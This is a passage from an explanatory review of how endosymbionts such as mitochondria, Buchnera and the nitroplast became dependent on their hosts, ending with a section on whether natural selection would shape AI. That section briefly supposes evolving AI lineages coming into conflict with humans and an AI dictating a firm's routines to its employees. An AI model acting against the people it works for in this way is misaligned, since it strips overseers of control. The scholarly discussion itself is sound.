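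In *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a mostly free-living bacterium. The bacteria reached the spores in all three injections, but at first only 3–11% of those spores germinated, compared with about 52% for the uninjected fungus. The researchers followed one injection for 20 rounds, during which the fungus's defence genes became less active. They interpret this as part of a shift from antagonism to commensalism, which is neutral for the host. Their fitness measurements suggest that the bacteria were still harmful. In one test after 20 rounds, 42% of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 67% of spores without them, and colonised fungi grew more slowly than in earlier rounds. Selection can therefore make an association more stable even while it still harms one partner.

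### Losing genes that the host makes redundant

An endosymbiont that receives amino acids from its host no longer needs the genes for making them. Mutations that disable these genes are harmless inside the host, so they can accumulate, and the useless DNA eventually disappears. This process, called mutational decay, also makes the symbiont less able to live outside the host.

*Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman, 2024) argues that biologists have paid too little attention to mutations that help a symbiont inside its host but directly harm it outside. This process is faster than decay, which depends on chance, because selection favours such mutations at once. In the light-producing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, for example, mutations in a single regulatory gene helped the bacteria colonise a new species of squid but reduced their fitness outside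 it.

The first genetic changes may even enlarge a genome. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a comparison of 25 genomes of *Arsenophonus*, a group of bacteria that includes free-living, facultative and obligate members. When these bacteria entered insects, they first gained many genes, including some for interacting with the host. Their genomes shrank only later, in the obligate symbionts.

Gene loss becomes harder to reverse as it progresses. The *E. coli* strain described earlier, which lacked one gene for making isoleucine, regained independence through a mutation in another gene. *M. rhizoxinica* has lost much more. *Mycetohabitans* genomes contain 3.3–3.8 million base pairs, the units of DNA, compared with 5.8–11 million in related *Burkholderia* bacteria (Yang, Anikst and Adamson, 2022, *Endofungal Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica Bacteremia Associated with Rhizopus microsporus Respiratory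 Tract Infection*). Yet researchers can still grow *M. rhizoxinica* without its fungus. A symbiont that has lost hundreds of essential genes would have to regain many functions at once, and bacteria sealed inside a host rarely meet others that could supply replacement genes.

### Why *Buchnera* accumulates harmful mutations

*Buchnera*, the bacterium that supplies aphids with amino acids, has lived inside them for more than 100 million years. In pea aphids, its genome has 0.64 million base pairs, about a seventh as many as that of its free-living relative *E. coli*. Some of the missing genes were redundant, but *Buchnera* also accumulates mutations that harm it.

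A mother aphid passes a small sample of her *Buchnera* to each embryo. In a small population, chance can outweigh selection, so a slightly harmful mutation may spread because its carriers happened to be in the sample. This process is called genetic drift. In the standard mathematical model, a mutation that reduces reproduction by 0.1% has about 90% of a harmless mutation's chance of taking over a population of 100. In a population of 10,000, it has less than one ten-millionth of a harmless mutation's chance.

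Isolation makes the damage harder to repair. Free-living bacteria can pick up intact genes from other strains, but the *Buchnera* in one aphid family do not mix with those in another. Once every bacterium in a lineage carries at least one harmful mutation, the lineage can almost never recover a mutation-free genome. If chance then removes all the bacteria with only one mutation, the best remaining ones have two. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet because each loss is very hard to undo. In 1996 the biologist Nancy Moran reported that *Buchnera*'s proteins had changed unusually fast compared with those of free-living relatives, as the theory predicts if selection is failing to remove slightly harmful mutations.

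Mitochondria pass through a similar bottleneck. *Endosymbiosis* cites estimates that a mammal inherits the equivalent of only 2 to 10 mitochondrial genomes from its mother. Mutation rates also matter, and they vary widely. Mitochondrial DNA mutates about nine times as fast as nuclear DNA in fruit flies, but typically at about 5% of the nuclear rate in land plants.

A host can sometimes escape its symbiont's decay by replacing the symbiont. Many weevils still have *Nardonella*, a bacterium whose genome has shrunk to about 0.2 million base pairs and which does little except help make tyrosine, which weevils need to build their outer covering. About 20 million years ago, cereal weevils replaced *Nardonella* with another bacterium, whose genome still has 4.51 million base pairs. A symbiont with as few genes as *Nardonella* cannot replace its host in the same way.

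### Moving genes to the nucleus

Endosymbiotic gene transfer is the movement of genes from an endosymbiont to its host's nucleus, which holds most of the cell's DNA. When an organelle breaks open, pieces of its DNA can reach the nucleus and become part of a chromosome. In a 2004 review, Jeremy Timmis and colleagues described experiments showing that such transfers still occur at surprisingly high rates.

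Most DNA that moves from the organelle to the nucleus does nothing useful. To replace the original gene, the new copy needs a control sequence that works in the nucleus, and its protein usually needs a label directing it back to the organelle. The cell may then have two working copies for a time, and the transfer is complete if the organelle loses its copy.

*Endosymbiosis* suggests why genes have moved almost entirely from organelle to nucleus. Mitochondrial genomes that have lost some DNA can replicate faster than complete ones, so they tend to become more common within a cell. If the missing gene is essential and has no substitute, the cell suffers and selection removes the shortened genome. But once the nucleus has a working copy of the gene, the shorter genome can spread without harming the cell. A gene that moved back would lengthen the organelle's genome and duplicate a nuclear copy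 that already works.

Biologists have two leading explanations for why some genes stay in the organelle. Gunnar von Heijne proposed in 1986 that some proteins are too difficult to import. Proteins that sit deep within a membrane repel water, and a cell that makes them outside the mitochondrion may send them to the wrong membrane. John Allen argued instead that an organelle needs certain genes inside it to control its own protein production. Respiration and photosynthesis pass electrons along chains of proteins, and a fault in one chain can cause damage unless the affected organelle quickly changes how much of each protein it makes.

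The explanations are hard to separate because many of the proteins at the centre of these chains also repel water. Both explanations fit *Henneguya salminicola*, a salmon parasite related to jellyfish. Its mitochondria no longer use oxygen to release energy and have lost all their DNA.

Absorption depends less on gene transfer from symbiont to host than the history of mitochondria might suggest. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* photosynthesizes with an organelle called the chromatophore, which evolved separately from chloroplasts. About 60 of the amoeba's nuclear genes came from the chromatophore's ancestor, but about 170 came from other bacteria. A host can therefore replace a symbiont's lost gene with one of its own or one from a third species.

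### Importing proteins from the host

Bacteria have machinery for exporting proteins, but it cannot simply run in reverse to import them, so an endosymbiont that depends on host proteins needs a new way to get them through its membranes. Most proteins imported by mitochondria and chloroplasts carry a label at the front end. Receptors on the organelle bind to the label, and the protein passes through channels in the outer and inner membranes. Mitochondria import about 1,000 kinds of protein by this route or related ones.

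*Paulinella* evolved a different method. Its proteins seem to reach the chromatophore through the Golgi apparatus, where cells sort proteins for delivery. Long proteins carry a label at the front, part of which stays attached after import. Proteins with fewer than 90 amino acids have no obvious label.

A third method appears in *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, a single-celled marine alga containing a cyanobacterium that converts nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. *The Transcriptional Cycle Is Suited to Daytime N2 Fixation* lists major systems this symbiont has lost, including the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide and the part of photosynthesis that releases oxygen. In 2024, Tyler Coale and colleagues identified more than 350 of the alga's proteins inside the cyanobacterium, many of which filled gaps left by its missing genes. About 62% had a distinctive extension at the back end that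 probably marks them for import. The researchers concluded that the cyanobacterium had become an organelle, which they named the nitroplast. Nobody has found evidence that any of the nitroplast's genes moved to the alga's nucleus.

*Living together*, a 2026 review, also treats the nitroplast as a true organelle. Because two related symbionts have lost the same genes, *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* suggests that they are organelles too, or are becoming organelles. This evidence is indirect until someone finds the replacement proteins inside them.

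Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues review the evidence for protein import in several other partnerships. The table compares some of these partnerships in order of genome size.

| Symbiont or organelle | Host | Age of association (million years) | Genome (million base pairs) | Host proteins detected in or on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sodalis pierantonius* | Cereal weevils | 20 | 4.51 | 1 |
| Spheroid bodies | Diatoms (single-celled algae) | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6 |
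| Nitroplast | *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* | About 91 | 1.4 | More than 350 |
| Chromatophore | *Paulinella* | 90–140 | About 1.0 | Hundreds |
| *Kinetoplastibacterium* | *Angomonas deanei* and relatives | 40–120 | 0.8 | 7 |
| *Buchnera* | Pea aphid | More than 100 | 0.64 | 1 |
| *Nardonella* | Weevils | More than 100 | 0.20–0.23 | 2, not yet confirmed |

Gene loss and protein import do not increase together. *Buchnera* has a much smaller genome than the nitroplast, but biologists have found only one aphid protein inside it. Aphids may instead supply it mainly with small molecules, such as the ingredients for amino acids. However, the searches for imported proteins in *Buchnera* and the nitroplast differed greatly in thoroughness. The main search in aphids detected only 1,940 of 34,616 predicted aphid proteins, so it could have missed many that enter *Buchnera*.

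Large-scale protein import makes absorption almost irreversible for the symbiont, because a rich enough broth could in theory replace the small molecules it gets from its host, but not hundreds of host proteins. *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* (2021) notes that nobody had managed to grow the nitroplast's lineage on its own. But even after about 91 million years together, the alga can lose its nitroplast and survive in the laboratory when researchers supply it with nitrogen compounds.

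### Timing the symbiont's division

A symbiont that divides too quickly can overwhelm its host, and one that divides too slowly may not reach both daughter cells. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives in insect guts, contains exactly one bacterium, which divides just before the host does. Three host proteins gather where the bacterium splits. One resembles enzymes that cut the bacterial wall, and another resembles proteins that pinch membranes apart. Similar host proteins help divide mitochondria and chloroplasts. Biologists have found only seven host proteins in or on this bacterium, so a host may gain control over division long before it supplies most of what the symbiont needs.

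Mitochondria have gone further. Their bacterial ancestors divided with the help of FtsZ, a protein that tightens a ring inside the cell. Many organisms still use FtsZ to divide their mitochondria, sometimes together with host proteins that squeeze from outside. On at least three occasions, including in the common ancestor of animals and fungi, mitochondria lost FtsZ and came to rely on the outer proteins. These mitochondria could not live alone without a new way to divide.

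Host control is still incomplete, because mitochondria with damaged but fast-replicating DNA can spread within a cell and harm it. Many cells destroy faulty mitochondria. Animals also usually destroy the mitochondria that arrive with the sperm, which limits competition between mitochondrial lineages.

Even after all these steps, a host can lose its organelle. *Monocercomonoides exilis*, a single-celled organism from the guts of chinchillas, descends from ancestors with mitochondria but has none. It gets energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen, and it still has the complex internal structure and four beating tails of its relatives. Complete loss is extremely rare because mitochondria usually perform several essential tasks, and a host would have to replace or do without all of them.

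### Merging through exploitation

None of these steps requires both partners to benefit at the start. Law and Dieckmann (1998), in *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution*, built the capture model described earlier to test whether two species could merge while one continued to exploit the other. In the model, the exploiter and the victim can live separately or as a joined pair, in which more resources flow from the victim to the exploiter than the other way.

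Each species has two traits that evolve. One determines how much it loses to its partner, and the other determines how strongly it tends to reproduce together with its partner, so that the offspring are also a pair. The rate of joint reproduction depends on the product of the two species' tendencies. This product is 0.09 if the exploiter's tendency is 0.9 and the victim's is 0.1, but 0.81 if both are 0.9. A tendency near zero in either species can therefore prevent a merger.

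Suppose first that defence has no harmful side effects. The victim evolves to lose less and less, while selection favours joint reproduction in the exploiter and opposes it in the victim. Eventually the victim loses nothing, being joined no longer matters to either species, and they do not merge.

Law and Dieckmann then assumed that defence makes the victim less fit for life alone. A free-living victim's death rate becomes

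D × e^(ωx²),

where D is its original death rate, x is how far its defence has evolved, and ω determines how quickly the harm grows. If ω = 2 and x = 0.5, its death rate is 65% higher than before.

As the victim's defence evolves, deaths among free-living victims can come to exceed births. At the population's equilibrium, births must then exceed deaths among victims paired with an exploiter. A victim now leaves more descendants if its offspring stay with the exploiter, so selection favours joint reproduction in both species. The exploiter still takes more than it gives, but the victim's defence has made living alone worse than staying, so in the model joint reproduction can increase to its maximum.

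The result depends on the defence still harming the victim when it lives alone. A victim that could switch off its defence outside the pair would avoid the higher death rate, and the merger might not happen. The model also assumes that mutations are rare and have small effects.

Law and Dieckmann took the idea of a harmful defence from Jeon's amoebae. In that case the victim was the host, and within five years it came to need the bacteria that had infected it. The amoebae support the assumption that adapting to a harmful partner can leave a species unable to live alone. But they are not a test of the evolution of joint reproduction, because a dividing amoeba passes the bacteria in its cell to its daughters anyway.

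### How mitochondria began

Other biologists think the ancestors of mitochondria and their hosts began by exchanging something useful. According to the hydrogen hypothesis, which William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998, the host was a microbe that lived on hydrogen, and the future mitochondrion was a bacterium that released hydrogen as waste. The host gained food, and the bacterium could have benefited from the removal of hydrogen, because a build-up slows the reactions that produce it. *Genesis of ectosymbiotic features based on commensalistic syntrophy* (Krishnan, Csiszár and colleagues, 2024) models a one-sided beginning, in which one cell feeds on another's products before any mutual exchange begins.

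The main alternative is that the first mitochondria were parasites. Early family trees placed them near the Rickettsiales, an order of bacteria that live as parasites inside cells. If that placement is right, their ancestor probably had about 1,200 genes, including one for a transporter that took ATP from the host. Cells use ATP to carry energy, and mitochondria now supply it to the cell, so the flow of energy would have reversed.

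*Endosymbiosis* describes how such a parasite could have become permanent without first becoming helpful. The host would need the parasite if it lost an essential function that the parasite could perform, and the parasite would need the host if one of its own essential genes moved to the host's nucleus. These two changes could keep the two together even if both had done better apart.

Genomes provide strong evidence that mitochondria originated once, from bacteria in or near a group called the Alphaproteobacteria, and that the host probably belonged to the Archaea, a separate group of single-celled microbes. But mitochondria retain too few genes to show clearly which branch of the Alphaproteobacteria they came from. One recent analysis places their origin outside all the known branches, which weakens the inference that their ancestor was a parasite. Biologists also disagree about whether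 the host already had internal membranes when the bacterium arrived.

Genes in the nucleus provide more data, but the origins of many are unclear. About half of the nuclear-encoded proteins in yeast mitochondria resemble bacterial ones, but only a small fraction clearly come from Alphaproteobacteria. The other bacterial-like proteins may have come from earlier endosymbionts or unrelated bacteria. Even a complete list of the ancestor's genes would not settle whether it helped its host. A transporter gene, for example, can be evidence that the cell was able to take ATP, but not of what it gave in return. Fitness in the first partnership depended on growth rates and surroundings, which left no direct record in DNA.

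Younger symbioses give some indication of which origins are common. A 2019 review by Sørensen and colleagues cites a study that used family trees to infer the origins of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts. The study traced 32 to parasites and nine to bacteria that were already mutualists, with one case unclear. These figures make a parasitic origin for mitochondria plausible, but they cover beneficial bacterial symbionts in general, very few of which have become organelles.

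## What absorbed and domesticated partners keep and lose

Mitochondria now divide under their host's control and cannot live anywhere else. Whether they have done well depends on the measure. Biologists usually count descendants. Two other measures are autonomy, which is the ability to survive and reproduce without the partner, and security against replacement, which is how likely a host is to keep its partner once something else could do the same job.

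Mitochondria are very successful by number of descendants, since almost every organism whose cells have a nucleus carries them or a modified version of them. They have almost no autonomy, because most of the genes their ancestor needed to live alone have disappeared or moved to the nucleus. They are secure, though at least one host has lost them completely.

The number of descendants doesn't show that absorption made this lineage better off. Some of its free-living relatives, such as the SAR11 bacteria, are among the most abundant organisms in the ocean. A fair test would compare mitochondria with members of the same lineage that never entered a host, but *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* notes that there are no free-living organelles to compare.

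### The case that only the host benefits

*Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* gives the conventional view that the early mitochondrion supplied energy in return for food, transport and protection from its host. Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis: the feeling is not mutual*, argue that biologists have assumed such mutual benefit without examining it well enough, both in organelles and in symbionts that feed their hosts. They think many of these relationships are better described as power struggles.

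Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, examined three benefits that symbionts supposedly get from a host: less competition, fewer predators and more food. They found that the first two are far from universal. Many hosts carry several strains at once, and root fungi compete more strongly inside a root than in the soil around it. A host's immune system can also act like a predator. Carpenter ants and tsetse flies use immune defences to limit the numbers of their bacterial symbionts.

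Symbionts receive food, but it may not help them reproduce. Free-living rhizobia can make certain amino acids, but inside a nodule they largely stop and depend on the plant for them. Garcia and Gerardo compare rhizobia in this state to organelles that produce ammonia. In corals, captive algae photosynthesise about as fast as free ones but grow much more slowly, apparently because the host takes most of what they produce. Sørensen and colleagues put the coral's share at about 95%.

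A symbiont that grows slowly inside a host may still be better off there, since the host may protect it from rare disasters. Suppose a free-living strain doubles every season, but one season in ten a drought kills all but one in a thousand. After nine good seasons and one drought, it has about half its original numbers. A captive strain that grows by only 10% a season but escapes the drought has 2.6 times its original numbers. Garcia and Gerardo mention two other benefits that a short experiment could miss. A mobile host may carry its symbionts to new places, and symbionts may acquire useful genes from other bacteria inside the host.

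Garcia and Gerardo conclude that, where there is no evidence that symbionts benefit, they may be more like prisoners or farmed crops than equal partners. They don't claim this of all endosymbionts, and they call for experiments comparing a symbiont's reproduction inside and outside its host.

### Life inside and outside the host

In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) grew *Paramecium bursaria* with and without its algae at light levels from darkness upwards. They also took algae from the hosts and grew them under the same conditions. At the highest light level, hosts with algae grew 5.0 times as fast as hosts without them when food was scarce, and 2.1 times as fast when it was plentiful.

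The algae did better alone than in hosts. Free algae became more numerous as the light increased, but the number in hosts fell at the highest light level. Light damage probably did not cause the fall, because the same light did not reduce the free algae. Lowe and colleagues infer that the hosts were limiting their algae. In bright light each alga supplies more sugar, so a host needs fewer algae and can give away less nitrogen. Algae in hosts also photosynthesised less efficiently than free algae at every light level, which suggests they were short of nutrients.

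Some algae escaped and formed small free-living populations beside the hosts at low light, where hosts gained nothing from having algae. The researchers found none at high light, where hosts gained most and the algae would have gained most by leaving. They concluded that the association was not mutually beneficial under any condition they tested. They expect this conflict to favour algae that keep the ability to live alone, which would slow any move towards absorption.

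However, the cultures lacked the predators and parasites that free algae meet in a pond, and Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that these could make living in a host more advantageous. The surroundings made a difference in an experiment on the light-producing bacteria of bobtail squid, which compared strains that are common in squid with strains that are rare there. Both grew equally well in squid and in filtered seawater, but the common strains declined in unfiltered seawater, probably because other organisms ate or outcompeted them. A test in filtered seawater alone would not have shown the advantage they gain from living in squid.

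Algae living inside a *Paramecium* still face a predator, because the host itself eats algae. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* reports that hosts keep digesting some of their algae even when they have other food and enough light for the algae to supply them with sugar. They digest more in the dark and when starving.

A *Paramecium* without algae digests most of the algae it first swallows, and only a few survive to become symbionts. A swallowed alga is better off as a symbiont than as food, but it may be worse off than if *Paramecium* did not exist. *Organellar Evolution* proposes that chloroplasts began similarly, as prey that resisted digestion.

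Other symbionts seem to benefit even by the stricter comparison. Bobtail squid release about 95% of their bacteria into the sea every day, and the bacteria are more abundant where the squid live. *Leaffooted bugs enrich local soil with their horizontally acquired symbiont* reports a similar pattern on land, where free-living *Caballeronia* bacteria increase in the presence of their host insect. Both symbionts can live outside their hosts, so researchers can count their free-living populations. An increase in those populations is good evidence of a benefit because it reflects what happens to the symbionts after they leave the host.

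*Polynucleobacter* is at the opposite extreme. This bacterium lives inside *Euplotes*, a single-celled freshwater organism that cannot survive without it. According to UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), hosts repeatedly take up these bacteria from the water and later replace them with new ones. Patrick Keeling, the study's senior author, called the arrangement "more like death row than cooperation". The researchers based their account on the bacteria's genomes, which can reveal a history of capture and replacement. Genomes are weaker evidence that the bacteria gain nothing, because they do not show how fast captive and free bacteria multiplied.

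### When the partner can no longer leave

An obligate symbiont can no longer live outside its host. Brockhurst and colleagues argue that its interests therefore come to match the host's, as long as the symbiont passes from host parent to offspring. This can happen even if the relationship began with exploitation.

This reply concerns what benefits a symbiont that can no longer leave, but Garcia and Gerardo ask whether the symbiont does better than it would outside its host. Both sides can be right about mitochondria, because a mitochondrion may depend completely on its host's success even if its ancestors would have left more descendants by staying free.

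Dependence also does not prove that the host benefits. In *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, Sullivan (2017) describes endosymbionts that take over a process in the host, or become part of it, and so create a need that did not exist before. The wasp *Asobara tabida* cannot produce eggs without its *Wolbachia* bacteria, although related wasps can. Removing the bacteria would make them look essential to reproduction, but the wasp's ancestors reproduced without them.

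The benefit of mitochondria to their hosts is also uncertain. Nick Lane and William Martin have argued that mitochondria gave cells the extra energy they needed to become large and complex. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* disputes this, partly because cells with mitochondria do not have higher maximum growth rates than bacteria of similar size. It adds that selection in a small population might have failed to prevent host and symbiont from losing functions and becoming dependent on each other, even if this made the partnership slightly less efficient.

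Hosts and symbionts may remain in conflict even when neither can live without the other. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026, preprint) models such partners. In the model, selection usually favours symbionts that exploit the host, because symbionts compete with one another inside it. Exploitation is more likely when each cell holds many symbionts, when they mutate or reproduce quickly, and when they can move between hosts. The host also evolves to extract more from its symbionts, and the two sides often reach a stalemate.

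Hosts can reduce this competition by limiting how many symbionts they carry or pass on. Each *Angomonas deanei* cell carries a single bacterium, so it has no rival symbionts competing inside it. An animal cell can contain hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, but each offspring inherits only a small number of mitochondrial genomes, which limits the variation that selection can act on.

### Mitochondria that make plants male-sterile

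The best-known conflict between an organelle and its host arises from the way plants reproduce. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen. A seed gets nuclear genes from both parents but usually gets mitochondria only from the plant that produced it, so mitochondria are rarely passed on through pollen.

Suppose each plant in a population produces 100 seeds and fathers another 100 through its pollen. Each plant passes its mitochondria to the 100 seeds it produces and half its nuclear genes to each of the 200. Now suppose a mitochondrial mutation stops one plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to produce 10 more seeds. Its mitochondria and its nuclear genes now both reach 110 seeds, which is a 10% gain for the mitochondria and a 45% loss for the nuclear genes.

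The mutation can spread because it benefits the mitochondria, although it harms the nuclear genes in the same plant. A nuclear mutation with the same effect could spread in this population only if it more than doubled the number of seeds. Biologists call the condition cytoplasmic male sterility because the mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

As male-sterile plants become common, plants that still make pollen father more seeds. If half the plants are male-sterile and there is enough pollen for all the seeds, the average pollen-producing plant fathers 210 seeds. Including the 100 seeds it bears itself, it passes nuclear genes to 310 seeds, while a male-sterile plant passes them to 110. A nuclear gene that restores pollen production therefore has a large advantage.

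Such restorer genes have evolved in many plants. Many code for proteins that enter the mitochondria and block the gene that causes sterility. Some species, including wild thyme, have both male-sterile and pollen-producing plants in the same population. In others, a restorer has become so common that the conflict stays hidden until a breeder crosses plants from different populations. The offspring may then inherit the sterility gene from one parent without the restorer. Breeders use this system to produce hybrid seed, because male-sterile plants cannot fertilise themselves.

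Mitochondria thus retain some power over their hosts even though they cannot live alone. They conflict with their hosts because their remaining genes are inherited separately from nuclear genes. If every mitochondrial gene moved to the nucleus, mitochondria would have no genes of their own that could spread at the nucleus's expense.

### Losing or replacing an old partner

In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues searched the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, the gut organism that lost its mitochondria, for genes that mitochondria need, including those for importing proteins. They found no sign of the organelle. The search could have missed genes that had changed beyond recognition, but a more complete genome published in 2021 led to the same conclusion.

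An organism that can obtain energy without oxygen may still need its mitochondria. The gut parasite *Giardia* gets its energy without them but keeps tiny remnants that help make iron–sulfur clusters, groups of atoms that many proteins need to work. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for making these clusters outside the mitochondria. This made the old system redundant, and eventually the whole organelle disappeared. A related organism, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has the bacterial genes but still keeps a reduced mitochondrion, which supports this order of events.

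A mitochondrion's security therefore depends on how many essential tasks it performs and whether the cell can do them another way. Plants that abandoned their root fungi after gaining another source of nutrients had fewer functions to replace than a cell would if it lost its mitochondria.

Cicadas have replaced endosymbionts more often. They feed on plant sap, which lacks some amino acids they need, and have long relied on two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, to make those amino acids. In 2018, Yu Matsuura and colleagues examined 24 Japanese cicada species. All had *Sulcia*, but 15 had yeast-like fungi instead of *Hodgkinia*. Family trees indicated that fungi had replaced *Hodgkinia* several times, and that some fungi had later replaced others.

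The new symbionts were close relatives of fungi that infect and kill cicadas. Matsuura and colleagues sequenced one of the symbionts and found genes for making almost all the amino acids a cicada needs. *Hodgkinia*, the symbiont they replaced, has lost most of its genes over its long history of living inside cicadas. This loss suggests that a partner living inside its host can become more at risk of replacement as it deteriorates, though it does not prove why cicadas replaced *Hodgkinia*.

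### Domestication and the working horse

Domestication can give one partner similar control over the other without absorbing it into its body. In Mohseni's summary, the archaeologist Melinda Zeder describes domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Her 2015 definition also requires the domesticated partner to gain an advantage over individuals that remain outside the relationship. By this comparison, cattle have done extremely well. There are more than a billion of them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in the seventeenth century.

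Garcia and Gerardo argue that a growing population may gain little in evolutionary terms, citing cattle, most of which people slaughter before they reproduce. Early slaughter is a serious loss for the individual animals, but it does not show whether domestication increased the lineage's fitness. If a herd keeps its size, the average cow still leaves one breeding daughter, however many of her other calves people kill. Many wild animals also die before they breed. A test of fitness would compare the average number of descendants per animal in domesticated and wild lineages, counting animals that died young.

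Domesticated animals often keep more autonomy than endosymbionts. Horses can still reproduce without people, and escaped horses have founded feral herds. On a farm, however, the owner decides which horses breed and how many foals to raise, so their numbers depend on whether people still want them.

In the United States, horse numbers rose during the nineteenth century even as railways spread, partly because people needed horses to carry goods to and from stations. Tractors and motor vehicles later replaced horses in most of their work. In a 2007 study of the country's equine population, Emily Kilby traced a fall from roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs and wagons as well as before, but owners had a substitute, so they bred fewer replacements and sent many working animals to slaughter.

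The horse population later partly recovered because people wanted horses for other purposes. An industry estimate for 2005 put the American population at about 9 million, with most horses used for recreation and showing. The older figures mainly counted animals on farms, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Mules depend on people more than horses do, because they are almost always sterile and each new generation exists only if people choose to cross horses with donkeys.

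## Whether natural selection would act on AI as it acts on symbionts

Like mules, AI models exist only because people choose to produce them. Some biologists and AI researchers nevertheless expect natural selection to shape AI, or humans and AI together, as it shaped *Buchnera* and mitochondria. Others expect people to keep breeding AI to suit themselves. The two groups disagree mainly about who or what will determine which AI systems get copied.

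### What selection requires

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). None of these conditions requires DNA, so they could also hold for languages, companies or computer programs.

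AI models meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, at least loosely. Models differ in ability and behaviour, developers build new ones from the code, data and designs of earlier ones, and people copy some far more than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, concludes that natural selection will apply to AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet and that dog breeding also meets them. In textbook natural selection, traits pass from a few parents to their offspring, change in small steps, and spread without anyone choosing them. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from rivals, redesign large parts of a system at once, and decide which systems to release.

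Selection might instead act on the firms that use AI. Firms differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily leave offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that AI could change this. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and decision rules, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a firm much like the first. Competition would then favour combinations of firm and AI that reliably produced similar descendants. Employees would keep their jobs only while they followed the AI's routines. This is a thought experiment, but the process it describes needs no change in how people have children and could happen within years. Its weak point is heredity, because firms also copy their rivals, which would blur the resemblance between parent and offspring.

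A third possible unit of selection is a person paired with an AI. People vary and reproduce, but the pair lacks heredity because one AI model can serve millions of people and a child normally gets its AI from a company, not from its parents.

### Rainey's three routes

To become one evolutionary individual, humans and AI would have to reproduce as a unit. Rainey describes three routes that lead towards this.

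On the first route, AI persists without reproducing. Developers keep updating a system that comes to mediate so much communication and decision-making that people's reproductive success depends on how well they fit in with it. In their 2025 article, Rainey and Hochberg treat such systems as scaffolds, outside conditions that make selection more likely to act on humans and AI together. Rainey doesn't count the human–AI combination as a full evolutionary individual because it has no offspring. Some theorists would relax that requirement. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. On that view, selection could act on long-lived AI systems, but this alone would not make them and humans a single unit of selection.

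In the second route, AI lineages first reproduce, vary and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with humans. This route most resembles the origin of mitochondria, in which two independent lineages joined. Rainey expects such AI lineages to come into conflict with humans, who would then need sanctions, policing or partner choice, as hosts do with symbionts.

On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new "autogenic" individual, his term for one in which a part originated within the lineage.

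### A child's AI copied from its parents'

Rainey illustrated the third route in 2023 with a deliberately simple example. In it, a law requires everyone to have a personal AI device, which learns from its owner. When people have a child, they must copy the contents of their devices to a new one for the child. This copying rule is enough to make the child's human–AI pair resemble the parents', without anyone building AI into human cells.

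Suppose families with one variant of the AI raise 10% more children than families with another, perhaps because it gives better health advice. If the two variants start out equally common and children inherit their parents' variant, 72% of the population will have the first after ten generations. But if a company gives every child the same new model, the larger families don't pass on their variant, and selection can no longer favour it.

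Rainey expects selection on such pairs to make humans and AI increasingly dependent on each other, until the law is no longer needed to keep them together. Rainey expects this dependence to develop much faster than it would with an ordinary tool handed down under the same rule, such as a hammer, because AI can learn from its owner and prompt immediate action.

His evidence that an outside rule can make a group evolve as a unit comes from an experiment on bacteria. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew communities of two strains, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mixture and started two new ones from samples of each of the rest. In a comparison group, they chose the survivors at random. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community in the comparison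 group, while the selected communities still contained both strains.

The experimenters imposed their rule throughout the experiment, so the result does not show that the strains had come to depend on each other. Rainey relies for that step on a mathematical model in which offspring communities kept resembling their parents after the rule was removed.

Time is a larger problem for the human version. The bacteria completed 35 rounds in ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years, and AI would change many times within each generation. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) accepts that devices and operating systems will change rapidly, and asks only that families pass on what the algorithms have learned. Even that would be hard. If each annual update preserved 90% of what a device had learned, about 7% would remain after 25 years, and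 the companies that wrote the updates would influence the AI far more than selection among families could.

The example also leaves open which parent's AI the child should get. Rainey infers from mitochondria that copying from one parent would work best, because inheritance from both could bring the two AIs into conflict. But the male-sterile plants described earlier show that inheritance from one parent creates a conflict too. If children got their AI only from their mothers, a son's AI would leave no copies, and selection could favour variants that helped daughters but harmed their brothers. Rainey is more concerned that a state, party or religious group could deliberately alter what families pass on, to serve its own goals.

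### Which partner would become the mitochondrion

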